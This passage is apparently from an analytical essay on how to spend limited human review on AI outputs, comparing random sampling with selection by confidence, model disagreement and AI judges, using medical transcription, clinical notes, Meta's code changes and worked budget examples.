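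The case for random sampling is stronger when an AI often repeats the same error. If 2 percent of a clinic's notes contain an invented examination, a random sample of 150 notes has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Once a reviewer recognizes the pattern, the clinic can search every telephone note for examination findings and correct all the errors it finds, which can number in the thousands. A Pap laboratory that finds a missed lesion can't run a comparable search, because the screener's other misses may have nothing in common with it.

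Catching a repeated error that affects one output in 10,000 would require about 30,000 random reviews for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, even with perfect reviewers.

Two measures in Meta's system make sense against repeated errors, although its engineers don't quite describe them that way. When a program makes the same fully specified edit in many places, people approve the program once instead of reviewing every edit. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can make in a day, from 10 to 2,000 depending on its record. The limit is meant to avoid flooding the system, but it also restricts how far a new mistake can spread before somebody notices it.

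An AI judge (a second model that reads an output and flags problems) is cheap enough to run on every output, whereas two full human readings of every Pap slide would have cost most laboratories too much. Random human review is therefore less useful for catching errors in AI outputs. Checking everything also worked better for Pap tests, where a one-minute look at every slide caught more errors than a full re-reading of a tenth of them.

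But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten of them and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They calculate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for this is

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With r at 0.21, a hundred judges would be worth 4.6, and no number of them would ever be worth five.

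Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge went wrong on the same items. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes. Cheap automated reading therefore strengthens the case for measuring errors with a random sample read by people, who have to find what all the automated judges miss.

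### Choosing outputs by confidence, disagreement or an automated judge

Any claim about how many errors a selection method catches has to be compared with how much it asks people to read.

The next table makes that comparison for five studies. Besides the transcripts and Meta's code, it covers scientific peer reviews that contain hallucinations, or claims a model made up (*HalluPeer* (2026)), decisions by large models (*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026)) and answers to financial questions (*Confidently Wrong* (2026)). An enrichment of 1 is no better than random choice. The figures show how many errors would reach a reviewer, who might still miss them.

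| What people would check | How software selects it | Share selected | Share of errors selected | Enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in medical transcripts (Karbalaie and colleagues) | At least three of eight systems dissent | 18.1% | 81.9% | 4.5 |
| The same | At least two dissent | 28.6% | 93.7% | 3.3 |
| Peer reviews (*HalluPeer*) | Specially trained detector | 23% | 20 of 20 | 4.3 |
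| The same | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 2% | 17 of 20 | nearly 50 |
| Code changes (Adams and colleagues) | Risk score | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Model decisions (*Calibrated Trust*) | The model alone | 49% | 69% | 1.4 |
| The same | Several signals combined | 79% | 87% | 1.1 |
| Confident wrong answers (*Confidently Wrong*) | Signals in the model's output | 20% | 7–25% | 0.4–1.3 |
| The same | Signals inside the model | 20% | 26–40% | 1.3–2 |

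Selection works in some settings, but the best method depends on the budget. In the two results on peer reviews, the trained detector found all 20 known hallucinations but selected 272 of the 1,161 reviews, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed three and would have selected only about 20. An editor with time for 20 reviews would be better off with Claude Opus 4.7. With only 20 known cases, a detector that misses one in seven hallucinations could also have found them all.

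The combined signals for model decisions would catch 87 percent of errors, but only if people reviewed 79 percent of the decisions. Using the model alone caught fewer errors but made better use of reviewers' time.

A model's confidence does little to help reviewers find the mistakes it makes confidently. On the financial questions, methods that used only the model's output found 7 to 25 percent of confident mistakes when reviewers could check 20 percent of the answers. A random sample of the same size would have found about 20 percent. Methods that used signals from inside the model did better, but many companies use models they can't inspect internally.

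The transcript results are probably optimistic. The recordings were clear, prepared speech by one person, and a single annotator decided what counted as an error. The annotator also checked for omissions against the systems' majority transcript, which may have hidden some mistakes all the systems shared. The 78 shared errors were 1.6 percent of the total and affected roughly one in 550 of the words all eight systems agreed on.

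Disagreement between models can also be harmless. *From API to Action* had four models extract data from 67 clinical trials. They agreed on the part of the body treated less than half the time, yet expert checks put their average accuracy between 93.7 and 98.9 percent. Most of the disagreement was about wording. The paper concludes that people are most needed to catch the rare errors that all the models share, which a review of disagreements would miss.

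Meta's figure also needs caution, because Adams and colleagues give it as an example of how the risk score works, not as a full test result. Even if the figure is accurate, the 90 percent of changes that the score does not flag include 40 percent of those that cause production incidents. Adams and colleagues also report that changes handled by the automated system were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system accepts only changes that already look safe, so those rates would be low even if the automated review did nothing. Meta could get a fair comparison by sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers.

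### Clinical records and notes

Oni, Sengupta and colleagues studied a harder clinical task in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (2026). A language model read the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided at each change of drugs whether a new line of therapy had begun. Clinicians had already judged the same drug changes, so the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing patients for review.

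One study examined what share of patients a clinician would have to review before no more than 5 percent of the whole group had an uncorrected mistake. Random review required 81.9 percent of patients, while choosing those for whom the model's reported confidence was lowest required 62.2 percent. The study's own method required 44.6 percent, and an ideal method, based on perfect knowledge of where the mistakes were, required 29.8 percent.

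Their method groups similar treatment changes and tracks how often clinicians overturn the model in each group. This works because the errors are concentrated in certain groups. Changes that involved a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7 percent of the decisions and 34 percent of the errors, while switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6 percent of the decisions and 5.4 percent of the errors. For a group with few reviewed cases, the method starts with a cautious estimate of the error rate and moves it toward the observed rate as clinicians review more cases.

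The simulation assumed that clinicians are always right, so real reviewers would leave more mistakes behind. It also included the correct answer for every patient, so the remaining errors could be measured directly. A hospital would not have those answers and would need to re-read a random sample of the unreviewed cases to know whether errors had fallen to 5 percent.

AI scribes mostly make errors of omission, which automated judges have difficulty detecting. In three published audits, omissions accounted for 54 to 86 percent of all errors in AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues removed one known fact from some notes, left others complete, and asked AI judges to find the faulty ones. One typical judge flagged 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of the complete notes. The judges were much better at detecting added or altered content, because there was a sentence to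 check.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of complete notes. If 200 of a clinic's 1,000 notes leave out something that matters, this version would flag about 74 of those and 50 others. The 124 flagged notes would give a doctor about three times as many omissions to find as 124 random notes. However, the 876 unflagged notes would still include about 126 with omissions.

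These rates come from notes that the researchers edited, and the judges' thresholds didn't carry over to real notes from commercial scribes. The lead author works for Composo, whose own judge was among those tested. That judge also did badly on omissions, which makes the result more believable.

False flags quickly use up the time available for review. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that used patient records. LLM judges given only the agent's final answer flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. At that rate, 100,000 mostly correct outputs would produce about 56,000 flags. The judges were more reliable when given the clinical evidence, but adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their reliability overall.

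In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts examined 606 automated flags on medical answers. Of these, 284 (47 percent) were real hallucinations and 235 were mistakes by the checking software. A low share of true alarms is tolerable if there are few alarms in total. Only about 9 percent of the slides that British screeners flagged in rapid rescreening turned out to be abnormal, and laboratories still found the method worthwhile.

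None of these methods accounts for how much harm an error would do. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on the stakes, the cost of review and whether a reviewer could do anything about the mistake. In its test, with a review budget of 20 percent, this ranking reduced exposure to wrong answers about as much as ranking by risk alone. It did better on a second measure, but that advantage depended on the paper's own assumptions about which types of error people can act on. The argument is sensible, but there is little evidence so far that ranking this way makes much difference.

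### Spending 5,000 reviews on 100,000 outputs

Suppose an organization produces 100,000 AI outputs and can have people review only 5,000 of them. Two percent of the outputs (2,000) contain a serious error. Reviewers find 30 percent of the errors in the outputs they read, about the same share as the physicians found in AI-drafted messages. A risk score flags 10,000 outputs that contain 1,200 of the errors, the same 60 percent as in Meta's example. The other 90,000 outputs contain the remaining 800. All these numbers are invented. The intervals in the table assume that the organization knows what share of errors its reviewers find.

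| Plan | Errors caught | 95% interval for the total number of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 at random | 30 | about 1,300 to 2,700 |
| 5,000 flagged | 180 | no estimate possible |
| 4,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | 147 | about 1,000 to 3,000 |
| 2,500 flagged, 2,500 unflagged | 97 | about 1,400 to 2,600 |

Reviewing only flagged outputs catches six times as many errors as random review, but the organization learns nothing about the 800 errors in unflagged outputs. Moving 1,000 reviews to unflagged outputs catches 33 fewer errors and gives a rough estimate of the total number of errors. The even split catches three times as many errors as random review and measures the total slightly better.

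Scaling up the 30 errors found by random review gives an estimate of 600 in all, which is too low if reviewers overlook some errors. The organization could measure its reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch, by slipping in 200 outputs with known errors, as a Pap laboratory can with abnormal slides. If reviewers catch 60 of them, their sensitivity is probably between 24 and 37 percent, and the corrected total is between about 1,600 and 2,500. Allowing for chance in the main sample would widen that range.

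The comparison changes if one mistake repeats. Suppose 500 of the 800 unflagged errors have the same cause, as when AI scribes invented examinations for telephone consultations. Suppose also that reviewers search for the mistake once they have found it twice, and that the search finds all 500.

| Plan | Chance of finding the repeated error at least twice | Average number of errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
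| 5,000 at random | over 99% | about 520 |
| 5,000 flagged | 0% | 180 |
| 4,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | 50% | about 390 |
| 2,500 flagged, 2,500 unflagged | 92% | about 550 |

Random review now corrects nearly three times as many errors as fully targeted review, and the even split does best. These results assume that the risk score doesn't flag the repeated mistake. If it did, targeted reviewers would find the mistake almost immediately. But an organization can't know in advance which kind it has, and the results on confident errors suggest that the software will rate some repeated mistakes as safe.

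The even split isn't a general recommendation. An organization that has just changed its model would need more random reviews, because it knows little about the new version's errors. One that has recently measured a stable model's errors could devote more of its reviews to flagged outputs.

### When a single miss costs too much

Some errors are so costly that the budget itself is the problem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to review an output. Let q be the probability that the output is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the output without review costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore worthwhile if

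q < 1 − r − c/L

In the example, reviewers find 30 percent of errors, so r is 0.7 × (1 − q), provided that they introduce no new mistakes. The rule then simplifies to

L > c / (0.3 × (1 − q))

If a review costs $5, a flagged output is worth reviewing when an error would cost more than about $140, and an unflagged one when an error would cost more than about $1,900. If every error costs $10,000, the organization should review all 100,000 outputs, because spending $500,000 on reviews would prevent 600 errors worth $6 million. A limit of 5,000 reviews would save less on reviews than it would lose to errors.

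Reviewing everything would still leave 1,400 errors, worth $14 million. The organization would then have to improve its reviewers or its model, or stop using AI for the task.

Even excellent reviewers may not catch every fatal error. Suppose three of the 100,000 outputs order a lethal dose of a drug. A random review of 5,000 outputs has a 1.5 percent chance of catching any particular one of the three. If people review every output and find 90 percent of errors, they have a 73 percent chance of catching all three. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to find more than 98 percent of errors, a far higher rate than reviewers achieved in any of these studies.

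A hospital can't assume that an automated judge will catch the errors that sampling misses. In Ghafouri's tests, MedGemma, a model designed for medicine, was the only judge that missed potentially dangerous overdoses. A hospital would do better to prevent such orders from taking effect, for example with prescribing software that rejects any dose above a fixed maximum, whether a person or an AI wrote the order.
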